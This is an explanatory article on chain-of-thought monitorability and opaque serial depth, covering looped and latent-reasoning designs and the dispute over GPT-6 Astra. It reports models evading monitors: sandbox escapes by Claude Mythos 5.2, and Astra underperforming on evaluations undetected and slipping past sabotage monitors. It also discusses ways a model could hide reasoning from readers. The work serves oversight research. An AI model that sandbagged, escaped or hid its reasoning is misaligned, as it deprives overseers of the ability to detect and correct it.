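In the proof of the last result, each written token records the output of one gate. For example, a circuit might compute (NOT $a$) AND $b$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. In the first pass, the model looks up $a$, computes NOT $a$, and writes 1. The position encoding at the next step specifies the next gate and where its inputs are. Attention fetches $b$ and the 1 the model just wrote, the feed-forward layer computes the AND, and the model writes 1 again. Each gate needs only a few layers because the outputs of earlier gates re-enter the model as tokens at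 the first layer.

The limits in the first two results still hold when the model writes only about $\log n$ steps, because a wide network could try every possible chain in parallel and keep the consistent one. A chain of ten binary tokens, for example, has only 1,024 possible texts. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly shows that a logarithmic number of steps barely helps transformers, while a number proportional to the input length makes them significantly more powerful on sequential problems.

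One sequential problem is deciding whether a list of shuffles returns five objects to their original positions. Li and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed depth can't do this for lists of every length without written steps, even if its precision grows with $\log n$, but that it can if it writes one step per shuffle. The proof that it can't do so without written steps assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with $\log n$. Complexity theorists widely believe this, but nobody has proved it. The result about counting 1s doesn't need this assumption.

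Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. On the shuffles, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions, while models with one did well. To test whether written steps help only by providing more training labels, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without ever receiving them as input. These models did worse than those with a chain of thought on all three tasks believed to be serial. On one of those tasks, repeated squaring, a single layer was enough once the model could write down its steps.

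The theorems don't predict where a particular model will fail. They hold the depth fixed and let the input grow without limit, whereas a real model has a particular number of blocks and a maximum input length. They also allow different weights for each input length, and they describe what some choice of weights could compute rather than what a model would learn in training.

### Opaque serial depth

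In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring the opaque serial depth of real models. This is the length of the longest computation that can happen between points they mark as readable, such as the input and output tokens.

They measure length as circuit depth, which avoids arguments about what counts as a layer. For a function $f$,

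$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C \text{ computes } f}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{length}(P).$$

The opaque serial depth is the largest $\mathrm{Depth}(f_u)$ over all readable points $u$, where $f_u$ is the function that computes $u$ from earlier readable points. Each gate in a circuit $C$ may add, multiply or take the maximum of two numbers, or apply a function such as ReLU to a single number. The circuit's size may grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, any model would count as shallow, because a circuit could store every possible answer in a giant table.

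Gates take at most two inputs, so adding up many numbers takes several rounds. Four numbers need two rounds, because the two pairs can be added at the same time, and $n$ numbers need about $\log_2 n$. The DeepMind paper works through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

1. **First hidden layer.** Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2.
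2. **Second hidden layer.** Each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
3. **Output.** The network multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. A shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one for a real model is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. In these bounds, $T$ is the length of the text in tokens.

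| Model | Blocks | Bound on depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8 \log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10 \log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16 \log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20 \log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's depth. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers and width $D$, the bound grows as

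$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big).$$

The $\log D$ comes from dot products and normalisation, and the $\log T$ from attention's sums over earlier tokens. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, whereas doubling the width or the length of the text adds one round to each of the sums it affects. Writing a long answer also hardly increases the depth, because the count starts again at every token.

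Mixture-of-experts models can gain parameters without gaining much depth, because their experts run in parallel. To test this, the DeepMind team used a program that calculates depth bounds automatically, with results about 28% higher than the hand calculations. The bound was 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. The team concludes that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense models.

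That comparison exaggerates the difference. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, and scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600. Gemma also normalises the output of every attention and feed-forward layer, which adds 36 to each block in the hand count and is unrelated to the use of experts. The two calculations also used different text lengths (512 and 128,000 tokens), but by the formula above this accounts for only about 130. A fairer test would change only the feed-forward layers.

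### Redwood Research's version

Any such figure depends on which points count as readable. In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more specific rule that companies could apply before training a model. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
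- Nearly all the tokens it can produce there got their meaning from that training. Markers with a fixed meaning, such as one for the end of a text, are also allowed.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data.

A model that passed its activations from step to step as text written by a natural language autoencoder would fail the third condition, because the autoencoder is trained to encode activations in that text. The condition allows ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible. An agent that keeps written notes or exchanges text with other agents has the same depth as a single pass.

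Redwood also uses more powerful gates. Each one may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may contain up to $10^{26}$ of them. For a standard transformer, the depth comes to roughly

$$\text{layers} \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{length} \rceil + 17\big),$$

where $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, so the estimate is

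$$26 \times (4 \times 11 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976.$$

Redwood's detailed count is 1,954. The close match is partly luck, because the formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, but 22 of this model's layers attend to only 512 tokens.

DeepMind's figure for the same model is 4,490, but the two figures can't be compared because the counts define a gate differently. Multiplying two activations by their weights, adding the results and applying ReLU takes three steps in DeepMind's count and one in Redwood's. The small network with a depth of 9 has one input and one output, so it would count as a single gate under Redwood's rules.

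By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many parameters. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, Redwood expects depth to double only every three to four years.

The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro mixes its parallel residual streams, it repeats a small normalisation many times, which adds 12,200 to its measured depth. Each repetition handles just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so hardly any reasoning could be hidden there. Redwood treats this as a flaw in its definition and suggests weighting each path by the amount of computation on it.

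### What models can do without writing

A model's depth limits how much reasoning it could do without writing it down, but tests are needed to find out how much it actually does. In the usual test, the model must answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The result is given as a time horizon, which is how long the problems the model can solve would take a person. On one set of fairly easy competition problems, when the prompt repeated the problem five times, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a strong secondary-school competitor three to four minutes.

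Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the whole set when it saw each problem once, and 51% when the prompt repeated the problem or ended with filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler had not helped older models. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which writing a row of dots before the answer worked no better than answering directly, as their theory would suggest for a serial task. The newer result is consistent with the theory, because extra positions let a model do more work in parallel within each layer but don't add layers.

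The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any intermediate steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model had solved this way would take such a student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

These times measure how hard a task is for people, not how many serial steps it requires. A model may recall a fact that a student has to derive, or try several approaches in parallel. A longer horizon can therefore come from better use of the same depth or from greater depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds evidence for both. Silent reasoning improved as base models became better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes.

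Gould and colleagues estimated time horizons of this kind for a range of frontier models in *Think Fast* (2026). Redwood considers such tests valuable but sees two problems with relying on them. First, there is no standard way to get a model's best performance without written reasoning. A model told to answer immediately may perform below its ability, while fine-tuning it on similar problems may teach it new abilities. Second, developers can't run the test until they have trained the model, whereas they can calculate depth from its design.

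### How much protection the bottleneck gives

The depth figures are upper bounds, so a model may use much less depth than they allow. No one knows how much depth a harmful plan would take, so a bound of 4,490 elementary operations, many of them rounds of addition inside long sums, doesn't show whether a model could plan sabotage in one pass. The figures are more useful for comparing designs than for certifying that a model is safe.

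The argument also applies only to tasks that need many sequential steps. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. Even on a hard task, a model could write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part without writing it down. Training can also compress several written steps into one pass, which shortens the text without making the network deeper. Redwood replies that the most worrying projects, such as a model secretly running unauthorised copies of itself inside a company, would require the model to develop and keep revising a strategy. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about the harms and doesn't follow from the architecture.

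A more basic objection is that text can carry a computation without describing it faithfully or legibly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented cosine calculation was an example of unfaithful text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a transformer could in principle learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text so well that no monitor would detect it. Redwood's measure does not address this objection, since it counts even garbled text as readable. Redwood defends this choice by arguing that requiring clean text would encourage companies to train for clean-looking text, which might make the text a less faithful record of the model's reasoning.

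The best reply comes from experiments. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little ability to control what their reasoning text showed. This would make it hard for them to deceive a reader. Another test is to paraphrase the reasoning, which should destroy any code hidden in the wording. Redwood cites an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model learned about as much from paraphrased reasoning as from the original. That is good evidence against heavy reliance on a hidden code, but it can't rule out use in a few important cases.

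The evidence on control has since become less reassuring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do it without instructions. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase models' control over their reasoning.

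Training may also be able to make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains the model to retain as much information as possible about its output in its chain of thought. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models that hadn't been altered this way, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

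If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on what models do. AISI tested this kind of oversight with a monitor that saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

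## Loops, recurrence and latent reasoning: designs that loosen the limit

In a standard transformer, results from the late blocks can return to the early ones only as sampled tokens. Several newer designs add another route. Redwood Research has worked out how each one affects opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do between readable steps. Some designs add a little depth to every token, while others let depth grow with the length of the answer.

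### Linear attention

A linear-attention layer keeps a running state and updates it at every token. In the simplest version, the state is a sum, which a circuit can compute by adding terms in pairs. A million tokens therefore need about 20 rounds of addition, as in ordinary attention, rather than a million hidden steps in sequence. A circuit can compute the fading state in Mamba models the same way, with slightly more work per round.

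DeltaNets use a more complicated update. The layer looks up what it has stored under the new key and overwrites part of it:

$$S_i = (I - \beta_i k_i^\top k_i)\, S_{i-1} + \beta_i k_i^\top v_i,$$

where $\beta_i$ sets how much the layer overwrites. Combining two of these updates means multiplying two matrices. If keys have 128 numbers, that takes about 8 steps (one to multiply and seven to add), so 20 rounds add about 160 steps to the layer. A whole block of Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 73 to 79 in Redwood's count.

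Kimi-K3, an open model, uses a variant of this design. Redwood finds it somewhat more concerning than a standard transformer, but probably less so than a model that reached the same depth with more layers. The state moves only forward through the text, never down to an earlier layer. Methods that read the residual stream, such as probes and the tuned lens, have mostly worked on recurrent models too.

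### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its blocks more than once before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about language-model design, explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. After the vectors pass through the model's 22 blocks, they go through the same blocks again, which makes 44 block applications per token.

Looping requires about half the block weights of a model with 44 different blocks, but about the same amount of computation. The KV cache is also about the same size, because each block produces different keys and values on its second pass. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

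Other models loop more. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B applies 48 blocks four times, for 192 applications. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two opening blocks, four shared blocks and two closing blocks. If $e$ is the output of the opening blocks and $F$ stands for the shared ones, each loop computes

$$h^{(r+1)} = F\big([h^{(r)}, e]\, W\big),$$

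where $W$ is a learned matrix that merges the two vectors into one. Training used a random number of loops, so whoever runs the model can choose the number later. With 64 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 block applications. Performance on a commonsense test levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and coding problems benefited from more.

Looping seems to help models use knowledge rather than store it. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step mathematics. Looping also modestly reduces the computation needed for training. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size, and estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

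Running the whole stack $k$ times multiplies opaque serial depth by about $k$. A looped model need not be harder to monitor than an ordinary model of equal depth, since running 32 blocks twice allows no more serial steps than running 64 blocks once. But a developer can make a model like Huginn run deeper by changing a setting, whereas a deeper ordinary model has to be trained.

Huginn's training also makes it partly readable between loops. Because the model may have to stop after any loop, its closing blocks must be able to turn the current state into a prediction. This works like a built-in logit lens, and Huginn can stop looping when two successive loops give nearly the same prediction. The lens shows which token the model currently favours, but not the intermediate results behind it. Models with a fixed number of loops are not trained to make their intermediate states readable in this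 way. In some looped models, the state barely changes after several passes, so they may use much less depth than the bound allows.

### When early loops can read the results of later ones

The limit of $k$ times the depth applies when each loop reads only the cache entries that the same loop wrote for earlier tokens. Nanbeige meets this condition because it keeps separate entries for its two passes. Separate entries take up more memory, so some designs let loops share them.

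Huginn has an option of this kind. Suppose the model runs ten loops per token but has only five cache slots. Loops 1 to 5 fill the slots, and loops 6 to 10 overwrite them in the same order, so slot 1 ends up holding the result of loop 6. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads that result from slot 1. It can work on the result for five more loops, then write the outcome to slot 1 in its own sixth loop for the following token to read.

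Each token therefore adds five loops to the longest chain, even though no token gets more than ten. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain can reach about 5,000 loops. The model still has to produce tokens to do this computation, but the tokens could be filler because the results pass through the cache. Geiping and colleagues noted that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops suggests.

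Depth grows with text length only if an early pass can read what a later pass wrote. If the second pass reads entries from the first, information moves up the stack as usual. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between passes, which halved the cache's size, but the model performed worse and they released the version with separate caches.

### Latent diffusion and continuous thoughts

Diffusion language models draft many tokens at once and revise them over several steps. In models such as LLaDA and Dream, each step fills in more of a partly masked text, and only that text passes to the next step. Redwood therefore counts each draft as readable, although it expects drafts to be harder to follow than reasoning written from left to right.

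Other diffusion models, such as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, also carry vectors from one step to the next, so their depth grows with the number of steps. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues at the company argue that interpretability methods can often reveal what these vectors encode. Redwood welcomes the work but doubts that such methods can fully replace readable reasoning, and predicts that they will be less effective on larger models.

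Some designs drop the restriction to words altogether. One approach feeds back a mixture of token embeddings instead of a single token:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \sum_t p_t\, e_t.$$

If "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" have probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, the next input is the average of their embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. A reader could still list the likely words, but text never contains such a blend, so what it represents in the model is uncertain.

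Meta's COCONUT, from 2024, goes further and feeds the model's final vector back into the first layer. In gpt-oss-120b, such a vector would take 46,080 bits at 16 bits per number, compared with less than 18 for a token. Training adjusts these "continuous thoughts" to be useful to the next step, so nothing ties them to the meanings of words. Overseers would have to decode them with tools such as natural language autoencoders, which can produce false descriptions.

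The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, combines both channels. It writes an ordinary token at every step but blends each new token's embedding with the previous position's final vector. The vectors provide a second path, so the model's depth grows with the length of the text. According to Raschka, this design shortened the written reasoning of a one-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after instruction tuning.

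The table applies Redwood's count to hypothetical versions of Gemma 3 1B. The model has a depth of 1,954, of which its blocks contribute 1,922 and choosing the token contributes 32.

| Version of the model | What passes on unread | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing from late blocks to early ones | 1,954 |
| All blocks run twice | The vector at one position | 3,900 |
| All blocks run 64 times | The vector at one position | 123,000 |
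| Latent diffusion, 50 steps | Vectors from one draft to the next | 96,000 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | The final vector of each step | 1.9 million |
| Ten loops, five shared cache slots, 1,000 tokens | Cache entries from later loops | 9.6 million |

The last four versions are far deeper than any open model that reasons in text. The large numbers give the depth a design permits and don't measure how well it performs. Continuous thoughts have generally worked less well than written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters, though researchers recently reported closing that gap with looped models.

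### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, another name for looping, but was limiting the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable. The report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development.

Many safety researchers were alarmed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of apparently crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy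 Network pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Investigators worked out what happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought.

Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If OpenAI made looping normal, other companies might loop their models much more. Some of the alarm also came from a misunderstanding. Looping adds computation before each token, and looped models can still write a chain of thought like any other model. Kahn's article instead describes them as producing no readable text except the final answer.

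Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He did not say whether Astra was looped.

If depth here means the longest unread chain in a whole answer, the statement rules out anything like COCONUT at scale. It left several questions open, however:

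- **The baseline.** OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. Redwood thinks the models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.
- **The setting.** Greenblatt pointed out that the number of loops might be a dial, set low for now but easy to turn up.
- **The unit.** Pachocki did not say whether he was counting depth per token or over a whole answer. With a cache shared between loops, the two could differ enormously.

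OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning.

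The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, part of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

The safety overview gives no details of the architecture. On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as reportedly looped. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary blocks.

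### Did the architecture make Astra harder to monitor?

Tests of what Astra can do without writing provide some evidence that it did. One forum author generated long lists of small calculations, such as "b = b − d", where each line could depend on earlier ones. Models had to give the final value immediately, and the author checked that they had used no reasoning tokens. At 50% accuracy, Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4. That is more than one would expect from a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4.

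Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long calculation from statistical patterns without doing every step. Two new versions of the test made this harder. One used only swaps between variables, and the other used addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All models did worse on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

Even these versions don't measure depth cleanly, because a model can combine swaps in pairs, as a linear-attention layer combines its updates, and finish 64 swaps in six rounds. A model that had learned to do this would far outperform one of equal depth that followed the swaps one at a time. The mixed operations are harder to combine, so they make a better test. The comparison also lacks results from Anthropic's models, because the service blocked the requests.

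*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), a forum essay, estimates how much extra depth might matter. It cites research on open models in which having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the time horizon for silent reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, which is close to the jump the UK AI Security Institute found between the best earlier model and Astra. But the open models differed in more than their number of layers, and repeating the same weights probably helps less than adding new ones. The figures show that a modest increase in depth could have a large effect, but they don't establish that it did so in Astra.

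Raschka doubts that looping explains the decline in monitorability described in Astra's system card. The card associates the decline mostly with shorter, less informative reasoning, and more capable models tend to write less because they make fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet few people would call Sol much less interpretable. This is a good reason not to treat short reasoning as proof of looping, but a larger model that skips steps may still reveal less to a monitor, whatever its architecture.

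Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) gave his own explanation in *An Alien Mind*. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning text, so that models have no incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between supervised and unsupervised text. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without writing any reasoning down.

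The November study in which OpenAI linked silent reasoning to better text prediction largely supports Pachocki, although he is one of its authors. It measures prediction by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. But the study also linked silent reasoning to some architectural changes, so monitorability might have fallen even without a change of architecture, with such a change making the fall steeper. draganover reaches a similar view after collecting evidence that better prediction consistently goes with better silent reasoning.

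Depth also explains some of Astra's changes better than others. A deeper model needs to write less, but it isn't obvious why it would be better at controlling what it does write. Training is a more likely cause of the improved control. In March, OpenAI reported that control over reasoning fell quickly with more post-training and with longer thinking, but its November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control. The effect of training presumably depends on what it rewards.

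Other experiments confirm that training can make models harder to monitor without any change to their architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports this effect when researchers compressed models' reasoning, trained them against a monitor, or fine-tuned them on synthetic documents. The UK AI Security Institute's December report also describes a decline in monitorability across frontier models, not only in Astra, although outsiders don't know whether the other models are looped.

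The public evidence suggests that pretraining and later training account for much of the general trend, but it can't show how much Astra's design added. OpenAI could find out by training three models on the same data until they predicted text equally well: a shallow one, a deep one with separate blocks, and an equally deep one that loops. If the shallow model reasoned as well as the others without writing out its steps, depth would not be the cause. If only the looped model did better, the cause would be something about looping itself.

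### Proposals for disclosure

Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they didn't know Astra's depth or how OpenAI had measured it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the release, asks companies to do three things.

First, they would report the opaque serial depth of their models, ideally as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They would include internal prototypes, because it is easier to abandon a design before a company has built products on it. Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They wouldn't have to see the architecture, because they could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims.

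Second, companies would regularly test how much reasoning their models can do without revealing it, and let outside experts check the results and run their own experiments. Third, they would publish a policy stating which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe enough, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

Redwood's definition of depth covers the whole answer, so it would count a chain that runs through a cache shared between loops. But a limit on depth may still give little protection. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, says the circuit complexity experts he has consulted agree that such a limit is useful only if it is very low. He calls a bound in the hundreds a "fake bound" (the forum essay takes him to mean hundreds of layers). By that standard, today's ordinary transformers may already be too deep for the limit to guarantee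 much.

Measuring depth would also fail to capture some of the most important changes. If silent reasoning improves mainly because of pretraining, a company could report the same depth year after year while its models became much harder to monitor. Agents could also pass parts of their caches to one another, which might allow much more unreadable communication with only a small increase in depth. Redwood Research acknowledges this second problem and asks companies to disclose how their agents communicate.

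To deal with the first, Redwood suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning with its overall ability. The two normally rise together, so a design that raised silent ability much faster than the past trend would be a warning sign. draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish how its models' silent reasoning relates to their perplexity, as OpenAI has done. These measurements are closer than depth to what overseers need to know, even though testing silent reasoning has the problems described earlier.

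Companies may also resist because some of this information is commercially valuable. Redwood concedes that its proposal means sharing some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it. The people involved are already familiar with the idea of reporting. Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already provides for such reports to go to its AI Office.
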